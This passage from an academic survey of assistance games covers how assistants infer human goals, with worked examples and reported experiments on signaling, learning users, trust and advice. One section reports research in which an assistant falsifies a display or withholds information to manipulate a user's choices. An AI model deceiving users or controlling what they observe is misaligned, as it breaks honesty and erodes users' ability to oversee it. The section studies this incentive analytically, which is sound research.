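Longer tasks often resolve the ambiguity by themselves. In the door game, the routes to two different cells may start out the same, but they must eventually separate. The ceiling limits what the assistant can learn from one action, not from a whole episode. If the person in the block task could make several independent choices like the first one, each side placement would double the odds of the low shape, raising the assistant's belief from 0.20 to 0.33, 0.50 and then 0.67. The only loss would be the help the assistant got wrong or withheld in the meantime.

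The assistant also does not need signals if the best help is the same for every goal. In Shah's pie example, the robot can make the crust without knowing the filling, so a hint from Alice at that stage would not change what it does.

Both conditions assume that the person's ordinary action is also good for the pair. In Stone and colleagues' payoff table, the assistant had nothing to infer, but the person's habit reduced the reward from 40 to 25.

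The size of the loss also depends on which human policy the designer fixes. Suppose that people who want the tall shape place their block on top with probability q, instead of half the time. With b = 0.2, the assistant will read a side block as a sign of the low shape once q exceeds 0.75. The expected reward is then 0.4 + 1.6q, which is 1.84 when q is 0.9 and the full 2 when q is 1. The assistant still computes a best response to a fixed policy, but people following that policy now signal which shape they want by where they place the block.

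A model learned from people working with a helper might recover part of the loss, if those people signaled and the model captured their signaling. In half of the episodes that Laidlaw and colleagues recorded, people were working with a helper. However, the solitary planning in their piKL models does not reward signaling, so the simulated builder would signal only as far as the clone learned to from the recordings.

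## Recovering coordination from best responses

Although a designer can't program people to signal their goals, the designer can work out how someone who understood a literal assistant would behave, then compute the assistant's best response to that person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this alternating procedure, called iterated best response, as a way to approximate the joint optimum.

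If both parties compute exact best responses, no step lowers the shared reward, because each party could have kept its old policy. The process can still stop short of the highest reward. In Stone and colleagues' payoff table, the assistant adapts to the person's habit, and the person's best response is to keep the habit, so they stay at a payoff of 25 instead of reaching 40. The outcome therefore depends on the task and the starting point.

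### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start from a person working alone and build up four levels:

1. The solitary human chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, as if there were no assistant.
2. The literal assistant updates its belief as if it were watching a solitary human. It also chooses by a Boltzmann formula, so it usually picks the best reply but sometimes picks another.
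3. The pedagogic human predicts how the literal assistant will reply to each action, and prefers actions that lead to good results.
4. The pragmatic assistant updates its belief as if it were watching a pedagogic human, and then picks the best reply.

Only the pragmatic assistant has to exist. The other three are models that it uses to interpret what a real person does.

The block-building task shows what the extra levels add. Suppose the low shape has a probability b of 0.2, and the literal assistant's rationality parameter is 1. If the person places a block at the side, the literal assistant's belief in the low shape rises to 1/3. It still prefers to put its own block on top, but 34% of the time it puts it at the side. If the person places a block on top, the assistant is certain of the tall shape and correctly adds a block at the side 88% of the time. The pedagogic human can therefore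 expect these rewards:

| Person's block | If they want the low shape | If they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the low shape should choose the side. Someone who wants the tall shape would find both moves equally good when working alone, but should choose the top here because it leaves the literal assistant with less uncertainty. If people reliably choose this way, each move indicates one shape. The pragmatic assistant then interprets a side block as a request for the low shape and completes it, even though it initially assigned the tall shape four times the probability.

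### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that these four levels reach the joint optimum under two conditions. First, the pedagogic human's best actions for one goal are never among the best actions for another, so each goal has its own signal. Second, signaling does not reduce the achievable reward. After any of these actions, an assistant that knew the goal could still earn the highest reward possible for that goal.

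The proof takes the limit as the pedagogic human becomes perfectly rational. The human's action then identifies the goal with certainty, so the pragmatic assistant can act as if it had known the goal from the start. Since signaling the goal does not reduce their reward, the pair earns as much as two fully informed parties would. No pair can earn more, so a fifth level would not improve the result.

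The block task meets both conditions. The side stands for the low shape and the top for the tall one, and each block is a correct part of its shape. The pair therefore always earns the full reward of 2.

A program can check the conditions quickly. Once it has the value of each pair of actions for each goal, the work is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of assistant actions. With ten of each, that is about 1,000 combinations, whereas a one-round game of that size has 10²⁰ pairs of policies.

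Many tasks don't meet these conditions. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip example, the person has three actions but θ has infinitely many possible values, so most values can't have their own signal. Signaling by making one of each item also gives up a little reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the case where one action is best for several goals.

Fisac and colleagues have a method that applies to more games and doesn't stop at a fixed level. Working backward from the end of the task, it searches at each step for a human policy and an interpretation that fit each other, meaning that the person chooses well given how the assistant will interpret the action, and the assistant interprets it correctly given how the person chooses. The method still has to plan over the assistant's possible beliefs, which is hard in large problems.

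Several policies and interpretations may also fit. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for a blue object is the natural code, but pressing blue for a red object works just as well if both parties use that code. Starting from a human acting alone helps to choose between such codes, because an action that already suggests a goal comes to stand for it. Models of language apply the same idea. *Regularized Conventions* (2023) describes a family of methods in which speakers and listeners reason repeatedly about each other, starting from the literal meanings of words.

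The procedure doesn't produce coordination if the solitary human's actions carry no information about the goal. In the earlier game where the human's action is useful only as a signal, a solitary human acts at random, so the literal assistant responds to every action in the same way. The pedagogic human then has no reason to prefer one action to another, and the pragmatic assistant can still only guess the goal.

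### The role of noise

When b is below 1/3, the result in the block task requires the literal assistant to make occasional mistakes. If it never made mistakes, it would complete the tall shape whatever the person did, so the pedagogic human would be indifferent between the two moves. If people then broke the tie at random, their moves would carry no information, so the pragmatic assistant would keep its belief at b and build the tall shape too.

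With some noise, a side block gives the person who wants the low shape a small chance of getting it. A perfectly rational person would act on any advantage, however small, but real people might not. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the advantage shrinks exponentially as the literal assistant becomes more reliable. The calculations below show how much this matters when b = 0.2.

If the pedagogic human's rationality parameter is 5 and the literal assistant's is 1, a side block raises the pragmatic assistant's belief in the low shape from 20% to 71%, enough for it to build that shape. If the literal assistant's parameter is 10 instead, the belief rises only to 20.2%. The person who wants the low shape then gains only 0.0025 by choosing the side, and would need a rationality parameter of about 1,800 to choose it 99% of the time.

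Too much noise is also a problem, because a literal assistant that acts almost at random gives people who want the tall shape little reason to avoid the side. With a parameter of 0.1, they gain only 0.07 by choosing the top.

The designer has to choose this noise level, because the literal assistant is hypothetical and observing a real one can't determine it. When b is above 1/3, noise isn't needed. The two moves lead to different shapes even if the literal assistant is perfectly reliable, so people have an obvious reason to choose the right one.

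People may be able to arrive at the same code without reasoning about noise. The simple rule "avoid the ambiguous move if you can" gives the right answer in the block task, and one participant in Malik and colleagues' pilot study described using a similar rule to choose ingredients. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only by calculation, so it remains unknown whether people would signal as the method assumes.

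### The risk of expecting signals

A pragmatic assistant can go wrong if the person is just doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare this mistake with the opposite one, in which a literal assistant works with someone who is signaling. They prove that expecting signals that aren't there is never the better mistake, whatever the task. The proof takes three steps:

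- A literal assistant is the best response to a solitary human, so with that human it does at least as well as a pragmatic one.
- A pedagogic human adapts to the literal assistant, so the two do at least as well together as the literal assistant and a solitary human.
- It follows that a literal assistant with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant with a solitary human.

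This holds even if the person signals imperfectly, as long as signaling does no worse with a literal assistant than ordinary behavior would.

For the block task with b = 0.2 and a literal assistant that makes no mistakes, the average rewards are:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic assistant loses reward when someone who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side, because it takes the block as a request for the low shape. The pragmatic assistant does better than the literal assistant only when more than half of people signal.

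The theorem compares the two mistakes, but a designer also needs to know how often people signal. Milli and Dragan therefore used recordings from Ho and colleagues' experiment with colored tiles, in which some people were demonstrating the task and others were only doing it. The assistant had to guess from a person's path whether each of the three colors was safe, so there were eight possible reward functions.

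As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal assistant did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the pragmatic assistant did no better than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, and its average was slightly lower, though not significantly. In simulations where the teachers behaved exactly as the model predicted, the pragmatic assistant did better, so the failure came from the difference between real teachers and the model.

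Part of the explanation is that some people who were asked to teach didn't do so in the way the pedagogic model predicts. That model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, while the solitary model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers with this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

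A model that mixed solitary and pedagogic behavior predicted the teachers' moves much better than a model of either alone, but using it didn't make the pragmatic assistant's guesses more accurate. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict actions better and still be worse for inferring goals.

In a small example, the assistant considers two goals, A and B, equally likely. Three of the nine recorded actions are ambiguous, meaning people take them for either goal, and two of those three came from people who wanted B. The other six each reveal the goal. One model correctly gives the ambiguous action a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so the assistant stays at 50–50 after seeing one. Another model wrongly gives it a probability of 2/3 under B and 1/3 under A. This second model predicts the recorded actions less well, but it leads the assistant to favor B by two to one after an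 ambiguous action, which matches the data.

However, the example depends on a wrong prior. Six of the nine actions came from people who wanted B, and an assistant that started with those odds would also favor B by two to one under the accurate model. The example shows that an error in the human model can cancel an error elsewhere, not that accurate models are harmful in themselves.

### Does responsiveness answer the objection?

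Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that accuracy isn't the only consideration. They argue that a pragmatic assistant is more responsive to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is correct.

This is true in the block task. With a pragmatic assistant, people get the low shape by starting at the side and the tall shape by starting on top. With a literal assistant and b below 1/3, they get the tall shape either way. The pragmatic assistant's behavior varies less, since it always adds a block at the side. The literal assistant changes its move in response to the person's, but in a way that cancels the effect of their choice.

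The reply doesn't refute the theorem, though, because it uses a different standard. Milli and Dragan ask how much reward people get when they behave in a certain way, and solitary people get 1.2 from the pragmatic assistant instead of 1.6. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask how much people could get if they chose the right action, but this control is valuable only to people who know which action that is.

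Which standard matters more probably depends on how often the two parties meet. Someone who wants the tall shape but gets the low one from a pragmatic assistant can start on top the next time and will then always get the right shape, but someone who wants the low shape from a literal assistant can't fix the problem by trying again. The argument for a pragmatic assistant is therefore strong in repeated tasks with visible results. For a single interaction with a stranger, a literal assistant is the safer choice unless the designer has evidence that most people signal.

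The claim that control improves "regardless of modeling accuracy" is also broader than the proof, which covers only tasks where every goal has its own free signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac report no experiment with people to compare with Milli and Dragan's data.

### Why not compute the joint optimum directly?

A designer might prefer to skip the levels and search for the best pair of policies. In a one-round game, either party's best response is easy to compute once the other's policy is fixed, but finding the best pair is harder because the two choices depend on each other.

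A cook wants one of six equally likely dishes. The assistant can bring one of three trays: tray A has the ingredients for dishes 1 to 3, tray B for dishes 4 to 6, and tray C for dishes 2 to 5. The cook can signal the assistant by ringing a bell once or twice, and the ringing has no other effect. If one ring means tray A and two rings mean tray B, the cook always gets the right ingredients.

Now suppose the assistant brings tray C after one ring and tray A after two. The cook rings twice for dish 1 and once for everything else, which works for five dishes out of six. Neither can improve on this alone. No signal gets the cook the ingredients for dish 6, and if the assistant replaced tray C with tray B, it would gain dish 6 but lose dishes 2 and 3. Alternating best responses would stop here, below the joint optimum.

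With three trays, we can find the best pair by trying every pair, but with 100 trays and ten signals, there are about 17 trillion sets of ten trays to consider. Finding the best ten is the maximum coverage problem, which means choosing a fixed number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage is NP-hard in general.

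Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this translation to prove their limit for assistance games. They measure performance by assistance regret. The two parties play T rounds, each with its own goal, and their regret is the difference between the total reward they earned and the total that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Because the full optimum is out of reach, they compare the parties with a share α of it:

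α · (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned)

An algorithm succeeds if this difference grows more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm succeeds in every game when α is above 1 − 1/e. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some fast randomized algorithm never outputs a wrong "yes" and has a good chance of outputting "yes" when that is correct.

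This limit is compatible with the fast method for the block task. The hard games have fewer signals than goals, so some goals have to share a signal, and it is hard to decide which ones should. No such decision is needed when every goal has a free signal of its own. The limit also applies to guarantees across all games, so an algorithm may do much better than 63% in a particular game.

### A steady human and a fast-adapting assistant

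Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also give a learning scheme that reaches the 63% share. It works because adding another useful reply to the assistant's repertoire helps less when the repertoire already covers more goals, and efficient algorithms can approximately maximize functions with such diminishing returns.

In this scheme, the human runs such an algorithm to plan policies for both parties, based on the goals that have come up so far, and then follows their own half of the plan. The assistant doesn't see the plan or the goals, only the human's action and the reward after each round. It uses a separate learner for each human action to find which reply has earned the most reward.

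Every time the human changes policy, the assistant has to relearn what the human's actions mean. The human therefore changes policy rarely, and the assistant uses a learner that can keep up with occasional changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the total regret is at most the sum of the regret of the human's planning algorithm, the assistant's losses while relearning, and a small term for unusually frequent policy changes.

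The resulting regret grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Over a million rounds, the average shortfall is about 3% per round, before multiplying by factors that depend on the number of actions. If the parties agree on a code beforehand, regret grows only as √T, and the average shortfall over the same million rounds is about 0.1%, before similar factors. The human announces each change with a prearranged random string of actions, then spells out the assistant's new policy. With ten actions for each party and a million rounds, the announcement takes 12 rounds and the policy another ten.

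The assistant's part of this scheme is realistic because any learner that adapts quickly enough can fill it. The human's part is much less realistic because people would have to plan for both sides, stick to the plan for long periods, and, in the faster version, spend whole rounds sending code. The scheme is better evidence that two programs can learn to coordinate than that a person and a program will.

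The guarantee also assumes that past rounds don't influence later goals. If an adversary can choose each goal after seeing how the parties have played, learning can fail permanently. With three goals and two signals, for example, the best fixed pair would succeed in at least two-thirds of rounds, while the adversary can limit the learners to half of them.

### Training both parties together

Another approach is to let two programs learn a way to communicate by trial and error, then replace one of them with a person. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant together with a second agent that knew the task and stood in for the human. In their experiments, both agents collected objects on a small grid, and the stand-in knew which of two kinds to collect. Each correct object gave both agents a reward of 1, and each wrong one gave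 them −1.

Woodward and colleagues gave the agents no separate channel for messages, hoping that people would find signals made of ordinary movements easier to understand. The agents developed several ways to communicate. In one version, each move by the stand-in carried a penalty of 0.4, and the stand-in learned to show the assistant what to collect while moving very little. Sometimes the assistant inferred what to collect because the stand-in stayed still. The pair earned 3.6 per game, compared with 1.2 for an agent trained to work alone.

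In another version, the assistant already knew the target half the time, so the stand-in had no reason to volunteer the information. The assistant learned to move into the stand-in's field of view to ask for it. The stand-in answered by stepping closer to the object only if it was one to collect.

Ten people unfamiliar with the research then took the stand-in's place in a fruit-collecting game. Each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, a significant improvement. Two agents that had trained together averaged 4.6.

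Nearly all of this difference came from misunderstandings. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. The other games averaged 4.7, about the same as games with two trained agents. So the assistants could work with people well enough, but they sometimes misread people who didn't signal the way their training partners had.

Joint training tends to produce such private habits. In one experiment, the two agents nearly always made their first move in the same direction, but the direction varied between training runs, which made agents from different runs less compatible. The habits can also be poor. *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) found that leading algorithms for training several agents together often settled on inferior policies in a simple signaling game. When the sender chose its messages by simulating what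 the receiver would infer from them, much as a pedagogic human does, the agents found the best policy in nearly all runs.

Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with a population of partners to discourage habits that work with only one partner. They expect this to help with people too, but the assistant would still learn to interpret only the kinds of behavior that appeared in training.

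## When people do not behave as the model says

An assistant that plans against a fixed human model can explain a person's actions only by their goal. If the model is wrong, actions unrelated to the goal still change the assistant's belief about it. In the earlier wood-and-gold example, a step east has a probability of 80% if the player wants wood and 20% if they want gold. A player who habitually starts every errand with three steps east therefore raises the assistant's belief in wood from 50% to 98%, even when fetching gold.

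### People who are still learning what they like

All the models so far assume that the person knows the goal, but people often have to find out what they want. Someone rearranging a desk may move the lamp several times to see where it works best, and an assistant that treats every position as a preference will learn the wrong goal.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study this problem with a multi-armed bandit. In this standard problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each arm pays a random reward whose average the player doesn't know. In the assistive version, every round has three steps:

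1. The person suggests an arm, based on the earlier pulls and rewards.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and what it paid. The assistant never sees the reward.

Regret is the average reward of the best arm minus that of the arm pulled, summed over the rounds. If the person's way of learning is fixed, the assistant again faces a POMDP. The hidden state contains the arms' average rewards and whatever the person remembers, and the observations are the person's suggestions.

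Someone who already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other is easy to help, because the assistant can pull the arm that the person has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total expected regret of this rule stays bounded however many rounds there are.

The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning how good the arms are. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, but the person doesn't know the second arm's probability. The person is greedy and always suggests the arm with the best average so far. If a few unlucky pulls bring the uncertain arm's average below 0.5, they start suggesting the safe one. Once the safe arm is also the most frequent suggestion, the assistant pulls it every time. The person gets no new evidence about the other arm, so they keep suggesting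 the safe one, and the pair loses an average of 0.3 per round forever. Chan and colleagues prove that in some bandits of this kind, the average regret per round never falls to zero.

An assistant that models the person's learning can prevent this by pulling every arm now and then, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise pulling the arm the person has suggested most often. The occasional pulls give the person evidence they would not have looked for. The average regret then goes to zero, as long as the person suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other.

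People who learn poorly on their own can be easier to help than people who learn well. Someone using a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift suggests the same arm again if it just gave a reward and otherwise switches to another at random. A person who follows this strategy alone never settles on the best arm. But if every reward is 0 or 1, the assistant can infer each reward from the person's next suggestion and follow the best possible bandit strategy itself.

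Chan and colleagues also trained assistants for several simulated people, using four arms and 50 rounds. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistant. In the last column, the assistant wrongly assumes that the person already knows the best arm and only sometimes picks another by mistake:

| How the simulated person learns | Assistant with the correct model | Assistant that ignores learning |
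|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors arms that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, the assistant that ignored learning did worse than no assistant. When the assistant had the correct model, the win-stay-lose-shift player had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best player working alone. The near-optimal learner lost a little even when the assistant had the correct model, because the training was imperfect. An assistant that passed on every suggestion unchanged would have done no harm.

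An assistant could do harm even when it correctly assumed that the person was learning. The assistants trained for the other four learners all reduced the greedy person's reward, by between 0.11 and 2.20. But the assistant trained for the greedy person helped all four of the weaker learners. Some wrong models are therefore much safer than others, though Chan and colleagues had no way to tell in advance which ones.

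In another version, the assistant chose each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the person pull one. It learned to try the arms evenly at first so that the person could compare them, then to watch what the person chose, and finally to pull the arm it had inferred was best. An assistant trained for someone who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage.

The simulated people all used simple strategies from the bandit literature, so these figures can't show how much harm the mistake would do with real learners. But more data does not always correct the mistake. For three of the five kinds of learner, an assistant that ignored the person's learning had a worse estimate of the rewards after five suggestions than before it started watching.

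### Advice that people may not follow

In a HAMDP, people accept every useful suggestion. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows, using a task of at most two steps, that without this assumption, advice that is correct for the task can leave someone worse off.

The person first goes left or right. Left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Right leads to a second choice, where left gives −1 and right gives 1. The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced person goes left at once, which is sensible for someone who would choose at random on the second step.

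Now an assistant suggests going right both times, and the person accepts each suggestion with probability α. If they reach the second choice, they get 1 when they accept and an average of 0 when they don't, so that choice is worth α. They reach it with probability α and otherwise take the 0.5. The expected reward is therefore

α² + (1 − α)/2.

This exceeds 0.5 only if α is above one half. At α = 0.25, the person gets 0.4375, less than they would get without advice. The first suggestion leads them to a choice they are likely to get wrong, because they will probably ignore the second suggestion.

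The remedy is the same construction that turns an assistance game into a POMDP. The transition function for a suggestion averages over whether the person accepts it or does what they would have done anyway. In this example, the best suggestion is left whenever α is below one half. In general, the best suggestions never reduce a person's expected reward, since the assistant could always suggest what the person was going to do.

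This guarantee requires the assistant to know α and how the person acts without advice. Dieckow and Murena's assistant starts with a belief over both and updates it after every action. The probability of an action is

α · [1 if it matches the suggestion, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) · (its probability without advice).

Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the person would take the suggested action half the time even without the suggestion. If they take it, the probability that α is 0.8 rises only to 60%, since they might have taken it anyway. If they do something else, it falls to 20%.

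Dieckow and Murena tested their method with simulated users who walk across a grid to a target and are attracted or repelled by landmarks on the way. When users accepted no more than 30% of suggestions, the assistant that learned about them did significantly better than one that always suggested the best move for the task. The learning assistant did about as well as one that knew the user's policy from the start.

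Assistants with a wrong estimate of α did worst when they greatly overestimated it. This probably depends on the task, because the two-step example gives the opposite result. There, an assistant that believes α is 0.75 when it is 0.25 reduces the reward from 0.5 to 0.4375. An assistant that makes the reverse mistake suggests left and reduces the reward from 0.6875 to 0.5.

In a final experiment, users became less willing to accept suggestions over time. An assistant that could also stay silent learned to save its suggestions for the most important moments.

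### People who change in response to the assistant

People's willingness to rely on an assistant also depends on how the assistant has behaved. A model can account for this if its hidden state includes the person's trust, with fixed probabilities for how trust rises and falls. The assistant then updates its belief about trust from the person's actions, as it does for the goal.

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) fits such a model to data. In its simulated task, a robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a person supervises. For each object, the robot either tries to pick it up or asks the person to do it by remote control. The person can interrupt an attempt and take over. A successful attempt earns 3 points, a failed one loses 4, asking for help earns 1, and an interrupted attempt earns nothing.

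The data came from 33 students. The model has two levels of trust, high and low. When an obstacle made an object hard to reach, supervisors with high trust let the robot try 94% of the time, and those with low trust only 43% of the time. If the robot succeeded with a hard object, low trust became high with probability 0.64, but success with an easy object did not raise it.

Mangalindan and colleagues then computed the best policy for the robot. Under this policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and it asks for help with hard ones unless the probability of high trust is above about 73%.

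Considering only the immediate rewards gives almost the same threshold. The robot succeeds with 75% of hard objects if nobody interrupts, so an uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. Asking is worth 1, so trying is better only if the supervisor will allow it at least 80% of the time, which requires a 73% chance of high trust. Planning ahead to build trust seems to have had little effect on the policy. The policy's main advantage is that it predicts interruptions.

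A policy that ignores trust has to use the average interruption rate, which was 18% for hard objects. At that rate, an attempt is worth 1.02 points, barely more than asking, so this policy never asks for help.

In a second experiment, 18 people supervised the robot under both policies, with 20 easy and 20 hard objects each time. The median score was 84 with the policy that tracked trust and 69 with the one that ignored it (p = 0.0007). In a questionnaire, participants also reported more trust after working with the policy that tracked it (50.7 compared with 44.9, p = 0.03).

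This is good evidence that the policy works in this task, but weaker evidence for the details of the trust model. The other robot never asked for help, so a robot that asked at a fixed rate might have achieved some of the same gain. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help with hard objects can restore trust. They estimate that this happens 13% of the time, with a margin of error of 17 percentage points, so the effect could be zero.

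A person may also change their mind about the goal after watching the assistant. Nakahashi and Yamada's implicit guidance agent is designed to account for this. Participants caught the better target about as often with this agent as with one that pointed it out explicitly. But Nakahashi and Yamada acknowledge that people may not trust the agent as the model assumes.

*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes a simpler approach, in which the planning state records how engaged and responsive the person is but not what they believe. As the person's attention declines, the planner can compare waiting, asking for confirmation and acting alone. This makes the problem an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to solve than a POMDP.

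All these models let the person change, but only in ways the designer has specified. If people lose trust for a reason the model leaves out, the assistant will misread their behavior just as it would with a fixed model.

### When the best response is to hide information

An assistant that plays a best response treats the person's reactions as part of the environment, so it favors anything that makes those reactions more useful, including control over what the person sees. In the earlier example of the two computers, from Emmons and colleagues, the assistant falsifies a display to find out whether the user prefers graphics processors or ordinary ones.

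They define an action as interfering with the person's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person strictly more information. "Strictly more" means that one could produce the less informative observation from the more informative one by deleting details or adding noise, but not the reverse.

The user in the example is short-sighted. They pick whichever computer looks better for the present job and never choose one just to inform the assistant. Suppose the right type of processor is worth 1 per job and the right brand 0.1. With an honest display, the user gets the preferred brand now, but the assistant has to guess the type for later jobs and is wrong half the time. With the false display, the user gets the wrong brand half the time, an average loss of 0.05, but the assistant learns which type to choose, an average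 gain of 0.5 on every later job.

The calculation leaves out what happens if the user discovers the trick. The modeled user reacts only to what the display shows, so in the model the assistant can falsify the display without losing credibility. A model that included trust could account for this loss, but only if the designer had thought to include it.

The assistant could avoid the deception by asking the user, but Emmons and colleagues reply that it may have many decisions to make, and that asking about each would be cumbersome. If the user and the assistant can communicate freely with each other, the assistant has no need to interfere, even if the user is short-sighted. The need can also disappear without messages if the user plays a best response to the assistant and the assistant has no private information, though the user may then have to rely on the implausible code described earlier.

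Boltzmann-rational people create a different incentive, because they make more mistakes when two options are close in value. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, someone must choose between two settings for a command. One setting is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual, which identifies the better setting and gives the difference in value, or a summary that identifies only the better setting. With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4.

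The person's expected reward depends on the rationality parameter β:

| β | Summary | Full manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |
| Perfectly rational | 4.00 | 4.00 |

At β = 1, the person chooses correctly 98% of the time with the summary. With the manual, they choose correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when it is 1. The assistant therefore does better by withholding the manual. If the person is perfectly rational, withholding it gains nothing, since they would choose correctly either way.

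The best choice reverses at β = 0.5. This person makes so many mistakes that knowing when the stakes are high is more important. An assistant that assumed β = 1 would show them the summary and reduce their expected reward from 3.71 to 3.52. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β, interference is best in some game. Messages would not help in such a game, because neither side has private information to share.

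Hiding information can also inform the person. Suppose a user wants to install one of ten versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software but can communicate only by removing versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones. A user who knows this policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, even though each removal deletes information.

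Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this broader sense. The theorem offers little reassurance about fixed human models, because it assumes the person's policy can adjust to the assistant's. With the short-sighted user and the Boltzmann-rational one, the assistant interferes under both definitions.

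A person who knows the assistant's policy can at least allow for what it might be hiding. Emmons and colleagues show that such a person can still form well-calibrated beliefs, although they will be less certain. Most users don't know the assistant's policy in that much detail.

### Adding the person's biases to the hidden state

If the designer doesn't know how a person departs from good planning, the assistant can try to infer it along with the goal. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) takes this approach with an assistant that starts with no data about the person and mainly gives advice, which the person can reject. The hidden state consists of the goal θ and a set of biases, which stay the same throughout the episode.

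One task is to plan a day trip by choosing from 100 places to visit. About half of the simulated people have an anchoring bias, meaning they refuse to consider any place more than 500 meters from their current route. When one of these people rejects a distant museum, the rejection is weak evidence of whether they like museums.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the person likes museums and, independently, a 50% chance that they have the bias. Someone who likes museums and does not have the bias accepts the suggestion 90% of the time, and anyone else accepts it 10% of the time. If the person rejects the suggestion, an assistant that ignores the bias lowers the probability that they like museums to 10%. An assistant that allows for the bias lowers it only to 36%, and raises the probability of the bias to 64%. The second assistant then has a good reason to suggest a nearby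 museum.

The assistant also needs a model of how people respond to advice. In De Peuter and Kaski's model, the person first picks an action a by a Boltzmann formula, using their own biased view of the problem. They then compare it with the suggestion a′ and switch with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · (Q(a′) − Q(a)))),

where Q is the value of each action as the person sees it, and β₂ determines how reliably they recognize the better one. De Peuter and Kaski set β₂ to ten times the parameter for the first choice, because comparing two actions is easier than thinking of one.

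To choose its advice, the assistant runs a tree search, which repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a goal and a set of biases from the current belief. They define one possible person.
2. Choose a piece of advice, favoring those that have done well so far or that the search has seldom tried.
3. Simulate this person's response, and calculate the reward according to their goal.
4. Continue to a fixed depth, then update the average result of each piece of advice on the path.

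The search accounts for what the assistant will learn without calculating every future belief. Each response leads to its own branch of the tree, and the simulated people who reach a branch are mostly those likely to respond that way. The averages in a branch therefore reflect what the assistant would believe after seeing that response.

In the day-trip task, once people had taken 18 actions, they planned significantly better trips with this assistant than with any of the alternatives, including assistants that first learned the person's preferences and then planned the trip alone. De Peuter and Kaski also tested a version that assumed nobody had the anchoring bias and one that assumed everybody did. Both did significantly worse than the version that inferred the bias, but only after 11 actions. Until then, attractive places were still nearby, so the bias made little difference.

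In a second task, the simulated person decides how much of three products to make and tends to overestimate or underestimate demand. The average rewards over 50 steps were:

| Who decides | Reward |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 123.7 |
| Person with advice | 185.5 |
| Person with an assistant that can advise or act | 175.0 |
| Assistant alone, after watching the person for ten steps | 165.6 |
| Assistant alone, knowing the true reward function | 187.6 |

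With advice, the person did almost as well as an assistant that knew exactly what they wanted. De Peuter and Kaski suggest that much of the advantage comes from the person's ability to reject bad advice, which protects them when the assistant has misjudged their preferences. This protection depends on the person recognizing bad advice, and some biases could prevent that.

### Overrides and temptation

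Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, apply a similar method to an assistant whose proposed action goes ahead unless the person overrides it with another. Overriding takes effort, so the person does it only if their own choice seems better by more than a certain amount. The assistant doesn't know this amount or how the person sees the task, so it infers both from the overrides.

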